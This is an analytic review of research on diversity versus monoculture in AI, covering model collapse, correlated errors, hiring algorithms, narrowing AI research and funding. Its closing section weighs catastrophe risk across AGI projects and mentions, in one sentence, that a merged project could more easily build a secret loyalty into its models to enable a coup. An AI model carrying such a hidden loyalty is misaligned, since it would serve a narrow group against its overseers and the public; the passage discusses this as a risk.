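Models increasingly learn from text that other models wrote, and repeated training on such text can degrade them. Researchers also fear a society-wide "knowledge collapse", a decline into a narrow and inaccurate set of ideas. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested whether several models resist collapse better than one. They divided a fixed amount of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small language model and trained each copy on its part. They then pooled the text the copies generated and divided it among them for the next round of training. After each round, they measured how well the models predicted real Wikipedia text.

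A single model did best over the first two or three rounds, but four models did best over ten rounds, or sixteen when a larger model was used. Adding models left each with less text to learn from, but the benefit of having more models outweighed this drawback as the rounds went on.

Hodel and West measured diversity with a formula from ecology that gives an effective number of models. All their models had equal shares, so this was the same as the actual number of models. The experiment therefore varied only what Stirling calls variety. It did not test disparity, for example by comparing four similar models with four very different ones. The models were also much smaller than commercial ones.

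*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) examined whether shared AI errors pass into human forecasts. Three models, all now well out of date (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro), estimated probabilities for 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose answers were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. This probably overstates how much the models have in common, because Spiro defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. For example, two people who independently answered "50 per cent" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors.

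Spiro then took 179 questions that were open when OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and compared the Metaculus community's forecasts from before the launch with those from February 2023. The forecasts had moved towards the models' answers, but Spiro detected no influence beyond a general movement towards the truth. The test had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. It also allowed people just two months to start using ChatGPT, and the Metaculus community had little reason to copy the models because it was much more accurate than they were. The result provides almost no evidence about people who depend on AI more heavily.

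### The case for monoculture

Raghavan has since defended monoculture. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) start with the most common objection, that a shared algorithm will shut the same people out everywhere. They answer that firms still have jobs to fill. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people will be left without work whether or not the firms share an algorithm, though the algorithms affect which ten. With a shared algorithm, the first firm hires the top candidate, the next hires the runner-up, and so on.

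A badly biased hiring algorithm could exclude a whole social group if every firm used it, but sharing an algorithm does not always make such exclusion more likely. Separate algorithms can also leave people jobless, even if none of the algorithms ranks them low. For example, someone who ranks second on every firm's list gets no job if each firm hires a different first choice.

A simulation by Kim and colleagues appears to contradict Hedden and Raghavan's argument. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. When 20 firms used randomly chosen language models, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3 per cent if the firms had picked people at random. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable. More importantly, the simulation counted interviews, and one person can have interviews at all 20 firms. Hedden and Raghavan's argument requires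 a fixed number of places that nobody can hold twice, as with jobs. They accept that it fails for film awards, which can all go to the same actor, and they leave medicine and criminal justice to later work.

Hedden and Raghavan take the informational objection more seriously. Separate algorithms with independent errors can together identify good candidates that any one of them would miss. Separate algorithms also explore more. If everyone chooses the option with the best record so far, a good option that has bad luck early on may never be tried again, but groups that learn separately are unlikely to all abandon it. They prove that in a simple model with two options, society is more likely to identify the better one over a long enough period when groups learn separately. This result supports Stirling's worry about lock-in.

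They counter that real algorithms have correlated errors, so replacing them with a single algorithm loses less than the models suggest. Market forces also limit the damage, because a firm can profit by finding good candidates whom its rivals' shared algorithm overlooks. They cite a proof that when firms can choose their own methods, the result is at least half as good as the best possible, and usually much closer. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also derives a limit on the loss in a hiring market and concludes that monoculture poses no grave risk to overall welfare there.

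Hedden and Raghavan's most interesting reply is that a monoculture can contain diversity. Someone could combine many algorithms into one *ensemble*, for example by averaging their scores, and give it to every firm. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, the ensemble selected the best people, separate algorithms did almost as well, and an ordinary shared algorithm did worse. The ensemble did best because it let every firm use all the information instead of only its own. In a simulation of repeated hiring, the ensemble again led to better hires than separate algorithms, and it left society about as well informed about the candidates. They doubt that anyone could always build such a system, since it might mean collecting every firm's data or asking every hiring manager for an opinion.

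### What the ensemble reply leaves of Stirling's argument

Where an ensemble is feasible, it is a sufficient reply to the argument from accuracy. But an ensemble relies on disparity, since averaging ten copies of one algorithm would achieve nothing. The reply therefore counts against keeping different algorithms in separate hands, not against having them.

An ensemble cannot supply information that none of its models has. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies how far several models that learn from one dataset can avoid all failing on the same person. Suppose one applicant in 1,000 belongs to an unusual but well-qualified group. A random sample of 1,000 applicants has a 37 per cent chance of including nobody from that group, and every model that learns from it may then reject such people. Reducing the chance to 1 per cent takes a sample of about 4,600.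 Training more models on a sample that missed the group does not help. Separate algorithms that share the dataset lack the same information, which is a reason to diversify the data whether decisions come from one ensemble or from separate algorithms.

Stirling's argument from ignorance concerns faults that nobody has thought of, which affect separate algorithms and an averaging ensemble differently. Suppose ten algorithms score applicants out of 100, and one has a hidden fault that gives certain good applicants 0 when they deserve 80. If each of ten firms uses a different algorithm, these applicants score 0 at one firm and 80 at the other nine. If all ten firms use an ensemble that averages the scores, these applicants score 72 everywhere, which may or may not be enough to get a job. The ensemble dilutes a fault in one of its algorithms, but a fault in the averaging rule, or a break-in at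 the company that runs it, affects every firm at once. Under ignorance, nobody can say which kind of fault is more likely, so the simulations cannot establish which arrangement is better.

The reply does least to address lock-in. Whoever runs the ensemble controls which algorithms stay in it and has a reason to drop any that cost more than their small contribution to accuracy seems to justify. The engineers behind the dropped algorithms then find other work, and the firms lose the knowledge needed to operate without the ensemble. Hedden and Raghavan expect market forces to bring in rivals with new information, but those forces may attract only rivals that are already good enough to make a profit, leaving out any that would become better only after years of use.

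Hedden and Raghavan also assume that there is one true ranking of candidates, which they acknowledge is a simplification. If employers disagree about what makes a good employee, separate algorithms can reflect their different views, while an average may satisfy none of them.

An ensemble would preserve more of what Stirling wanted if its parts had different owners and each could run on its own. Its users would then be paying to maintain alternatives that usually add little accuracy, and they would have to judge how much to pay when they set the diversity weight.

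## Whether AI research is narrowing, and the case for several paths

An ensemble can combine only methods that somebody has developed, so the range of research limits every other kind of diversity in AI. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2022) measured that range with the Rao-Stirling index in *A narrowing of AI research?*. Their study is the most direct application of Stirling's measure to AI research, and the basis for the OECD essay by two of them.

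### Measuring the range of AI research

Klinger and colleagues downloaded all 1.84 million papers posted up to August 2020 on arXiv, a website where researchers share papers before peer review. To find the AI papers, they started with about 89,000 papers in four categories devoted to AI and machine learning. They picked out terms that were unusually common there, then searched the other categories for papers that used those terms heavily.

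Next they ran a topic model on the papers' abstracts, which grouped words that tend to occur together into topics. It found 750 topics, and they discarded 193 that were too generic or too hard to interpret. They used the rest as Stirling's types. A topic's share was its weight in the year's research, and two topics were far apart if they seldom appeared in the same paper.

The researchers calculated three families of measures, with three versions of each. The balance measures, which include the HHI, use only the topics' shares. A measure devised by the economist Martin Weitzman uses only the distances between topics. It arranges the topics in a tree and adds up the branch lengths, so a tiny topic can count as much as a huge one. The Rao-Stirling index uses both shares and distances.

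On the balance and Rao-Stirling measures, diversity rose strongly after 2012 and stagnated from 2017. Most versions of Weitzman's measure rose and levelled off earlier. The pattern largely held when the researchers selected AI papers by citations, when they used another topic model, and when they sampled 1,000 papers from each year so that the recent boom would not dominate. Some of these checks showed a slight decline at the end, but the paper's main finding is that diversity stopped growing, not that it shrank.

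Topics are also different from research paths. The dominant path is deep learning, which trains large networks of artificial neurons to find patterns in data. If every researcher switched to deep learning but applied it to a different problem, the index could rise, because the problems would count as separate topics even though the method was the same. Something like this may have happened after 2012, when deep learning spread into new uses. Topics in computer vision and language grew quickly then, while topics linked to symbolic methods, which rely on explicit rules and logic, lost share. The index can also understate the diversity of paths. When researchers start to combine two methods, the topics appear together more often and the distance between them shrinks, even though the hybrid may be a new path.

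### Companies and universities

Klinger and colleagues compared papers that had a company author with all other papers by repeatedly drawing random samples of 1,000 from each group. The company papers were less diverse on every measure. Companies concentrated on language, vision, online search, advertising and hardware for deep learning. Universities did relatively more work on health, law, ethics and methods outside deep learning.

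The evidence about individual organisations is weaker. The researchers studied 188 of them from 2018 to 2020, controlling for how much each published. Being a company was associated with lower diversity in all six regressions that used the Rao-Stirling index. However, the t-value was above 2 in size, a common threshold for statistical significance, in only two of the six, and both used the same version of the index. The paper marks all six estimates as significant at the 10 per cent level, although one has a t-value of −0.28, which is too small to justify that. One of the two stronger estimates is also hard to interpret because its model includes a separate adjustment for each organisation, which absorbs any fixed trait, including being a company.

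Company papers were more prominent, averaging 26.5 citations against 13.6 for the rest. They still received about twice as many after the researchers allowed for topic, year and the size of the collaboration. Companies also worked most with elite American universities. Stanford, MIT, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon had some of the narrowest research for the amount they published, although these estimates are imprecise.

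Klinger and colleagues acknowledge that their study is descriptive. Company researchers may have pulled the field towards their own interests, or companies may have hired the people who were already doing the most influential work.

### Why research might narrow

Klinger and colleagues use research on lock-in to explain why a field might converge on one method. The first factor is economies of scale. A method costs a lot to develop but little to reuse, which adds to the increasing returns that Stirling describes.

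Hardware can also favour one method for reasons unrelated to its merits. Many of the ideas behind deep learning date from the 1950s and 1980s, but researchers could not use them at scale until the 2010s. Part of the change came from graphics processors, which manufacturers had designed for video games but which happened to suit neural networks. The computer scientist Sara Hooker calls this a "hardware lottery". After deep learning succeeded, investors paid for more of the data and computers it needs.

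The last force is that whoever keeps an alternative alive receives only part of the benefit. Suppose a company spends 10 million dollars a year maintaining an alternative method. Each year, the leading method has a 5 per cent chance of failing. If it fails, the alternative is worth a billion dollars to society, and the company can capture a tenth of that. The expected benefit is 50 million dollars a year for society but only 5 million for the company, which is less than the project costs, so the company closes it. Klinger and colleagues cite economic models in which researchers crowd into the dominant technology for similar reasons, even when everyone would be better off if some stayed out.

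### Evidence since 2020

In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025, including about 440,000 in computer science. For each year they compared the technical terms in random pairs of papers, using a distance that is 0 when two papers use the same terms equally often and 1 when they share none. The average distance hardly changed in mathematics and physics, but in computer science it fell by 0.016 over the decade, with the fall slowing slightly after 2022.

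Two random papers share few terms, so distances in this study are normally close to 1, the value for complete difference. The fall is therefore less trivial than it looks. If the average started at 0.98, its gap from 1 grew from 0.02 to 0.036.

But the study covers all of computer science, which could become more uniform because AI takes up more of it. If two AI papers were on average 0.96 apart and every other pair 0.98 apart, an increase in AI's share from 30 to 70 per cent of all papers would lower the overall average by 0.008, half of the observed decline, even if AI research stayed as varied as before. Formatting may account for some of the rest. Bekkerman and colleagues found that standard phrases made biomedical papers look more alike, and removed 105 such terms from health and life science papers, but not from computer science papers. In computer science, the name of one AI conference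 rose from the 107th most common term to the 15th, probably because reference lists nearly doubled in length.

Two other studies examine topics within AI research. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) followed five publication venues from 2017 to 2025. At one that specialises in language, the number of papers on large language models rose from almost none to about 445 in 2025. Narrower tasks, such as correcting grammar, lost share because the number of papers on them stayed roughly the same. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026), which sorted 150 topics into rising, stable and declining groups, also suggests that deep learning overshadows other topics. Neither study shows that alternatives have disappeared, since a group that publishes as many papers as it did ten years ago may still preserve its knowledge, even if it is a small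 part of the field.

In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences, excluding computer science and mathematics because those fields develop AI methods. Papers that used AI covered a 4.63 per cent narrower range of topics than papers that did not, and they tended to cluster where data were plentiful. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers. Because the study covers sciences that use AI, it cannot show whether AI researchers are abandoning alternatives to deep learning, and so cannot confirm the result by Klinger and colleagues. It does illustrate the same conflict between what benefits each researcher and what widens the field.

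There is good evidence of convergence on deep learning and language models, but much weaker evidence that AI research has become less diverse by Stirling's measure. Nobody appears to have repeated the 2022 calculation on later papers, or with methods instead of topics as the types.

### What funders could do

Klinger and colleagues list several policies but don't claim to know which would work. Governments could give academics enough computing power to work independently of companies, and slow the flow of researchers into industry. They could also fund AI in fields where data are scarce, or make developers bear the cost of failures and pollution. New benchmarks could reward strengths that current tests ignore, such as low energy use. In their OECD essay, Mateos-Garcia and Klinger add that funders need to be patient and tolerate failure.

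Some of these policies might not increase diversity, because they fund institutions rather than alternative research paths. A university with more computers may use them for deep learning, the method that benefits most from them, and the elite universities most likely to receive them already have narrow research profiles.

Klinger and colleagues also describe three obstacles for policymakers. The first is incentives, because policymakers too want quick economic results and fear falling behind other countries. The second is information, because applicants know more than funders about how good or unusual a project is and can present weak work as a contribution to diversity. Stirling warned about the same tactic in energy policy. The third is scale, because most public research budgets are small compared with those of the large technology companies.

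The scale problem may be less serious if the aim is only to keep alternatives alive. Klinger and colleagues suggest estimating a "minimum viable threshold" for each topic, below which research on it cannot sustain itself. Stirling's formula has no such threshold, and its score rises fastest with the first small amount of money, even if that amount is too little to keep a single research group together. A funder might therefore do better to support a few alternatives properly than to give a little to each.

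### Several goals as well as several methods

Research can also narrow in its aims. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) object to organising the field around artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that equals people across most tasks. They argue that researchers disagree about what AGI is, and that the shared word hides this. OpenAI publicly defines AGI as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, but according to press reports they cite, an agreement with Microsoft defined it by the ability to generate 100 billion dollars in profit.

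They also warn of a "goal lottery", in which luck or money, rather than merit, determines what a field pursues. Their example is deep learning, which researchers neglected for decades while industry favored expert systems, programs built from specialists' hand-written rules. They recommend that the field pursue many specific goals by many routes and spread its computing power more evenly among them.

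Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that defining AGI more precisely would not resolve its conflict with pluralism, because people usually adopt AGI as a goal out of a desire for a single vision for the field. They accept that a common goal can be necessary in some circumstances, such as responding to climate change.

They do not use Stirling's measure, but their argument corresponds to his point about accommodating people with different values. They also separate the choice of goals from the choice of methods, which people often conflate when debating deep learning. A field could use many methods to pursue one goal, or the reverse. The success of deep learning is an argument against spending heavily on other methods, but it does not show that AGI is a better goal than, say, cheaper medical diagnosis.

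### The price of alternatives

In 2022 Klinger and colleagues supported their case by listing deep learning's weaknesses, including poor performance outside its training data, high energy use and bias. The philosopher David Danks made a similar case in a 2023 interview with Bennie Mols, saying that deep learning "crowds everything else out" and was not good at symbolic reasoning or planning. He also said that ChatGPT had done very badly on his students' assignments.

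These lists are out of date as descriptions of what deep learning can do. The method has since become strong at reasoning and planning, and it already had a long record in science. Hao and colleagues mention AlphaFold, the protein-structure program behind a 2024 Nobel Prize, and a system that found faster ways to multiply matrices. Deep learning consists largely of multiplying matrices, so the second result speeds up the method that produced it, a new kind of increasing return.

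Funding alternatives sacrifices more performance as the leading path improves. In the earlier example of a leading path that scores 1.0 and an alternative that scores 0.6, a diversity weight of 1 gave the alternative 28 per cent of the money. If the leader improves until the alternative is worth only 0.2 relative to it, the alternative's best share drops to about 6 per cent, and at 0.1 it is zero. Mateos-Garcia and Klinger concede that concentration may be efficient because it keeps people out of dead ends. The history of deep learning, a neglected method that eventually won, is not a decisive answer to them, because people tend to forget the methods that deserved their neglect.

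But a record of good performance is weak evidence that a method lacks the hidden faults that worried Stirling. CFCs, for example, worked very well for decades before scientists discovered that they damage the ozone layer. Success also leads more people to depend on a method, so a hidden fault would do more damage. Alternatives therefore become more valuable as a method succeeds, even though pursuing them means giving up more.

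No one knows whether any alternative to deep learning would be safer. A rule-based program may be easier to inspect, but if it can do far less than a deep learning system, that may be the only reason for its good safety record. A fair comparison needs two systems of similar ability built by different methods, which is hard to arrange because alternatives have received so little investment. A hazard might also come from the goals people give powerful systems rather than the method, in which case changing the method would not protect against it.

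### When one failure is too many

Diversity helps when only one option needs to work, but it can hurt when every option must avoid failing. Suppose ten independent projects each have a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe with advanced AI. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18 per cent. If competition leads all ten to cut corners, raising each project's chance to 5 per cent, the chance of at least one catastrophe rises to 40 per cent.

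A version of this objection appears in the debate over whether Western countries should merge their AGI efforts. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) notes that a single project would give thieves fewer systems to attack and reduce racing among Western developers. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* favours at least a short monopoly for a group of mainly democratic countries, which could slow development at the most dangerous stage. Its author has since become more hesitant, partly because ordinary commercial incentives now seem more likely to make AI do what its developers intend.

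The figure of 18 per cent depends on the projects failing independently. If all ten use the same method and share one hidden fault, they fail together or not at all, and the chance of a catastrophe is again 2 per cent. Correlated errors make a backup useless, but here they reduce the chance that any project fails. However, if one does fail, they all do, and no sound system is left to help contain the damage. Independent projects are therefore far safer if the world could survive one failed project with nine sound ones still running. If it could not, the objection succeeds, and diversity among such projects should count as a disadvantage.

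Merging the projects could also change the 2 per cent. The Forethought note from 2024 suggests that rivals have reasons to scrutinise each other's systems, and that an American merger might provoke China to speed up and try harder to steal the technology. The note calls the overall effect very unclear, but tentatively concludes that merging would probably be harmful because it would concentrate power. A single project would have no Western competitor able to expose misconduct, less reason to share its best systems, and closer ties to the US government. Somebody could also more easily build a secret loyalty into its models, which would make a coup more likely. The essay *ai centralization and the one ring* is deliberately one-sided about the dangers of concentrated power, but it concedes that decentralised development may make high safety standards harder to coordinate.

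Internal checks could limit these dangers, but the owners of a monopoly can remove a check more easily than they can remove a competitor. The international proposal, for example, requires a two-thirds majority for major decisions but gives the United States 52 per cent of the votes, enough to decide everything else alone.

The objection applies to the number of dangerous projects, which does not determine the number of research paths, since one project could explore several methods. Forethought's draft treaty would require permission only for training runs above a very high computation threshold, so researchers elsewhere could keep working on other methods at a smaller scale, where a failure is less likely to be catastrophic. This would preserve much of what Stirling wanted from diversity at little added risk. It would not protect methods whose value, like that of deep learning before graphics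 processors, becomes clear only at a scale their supporters cannot reach.
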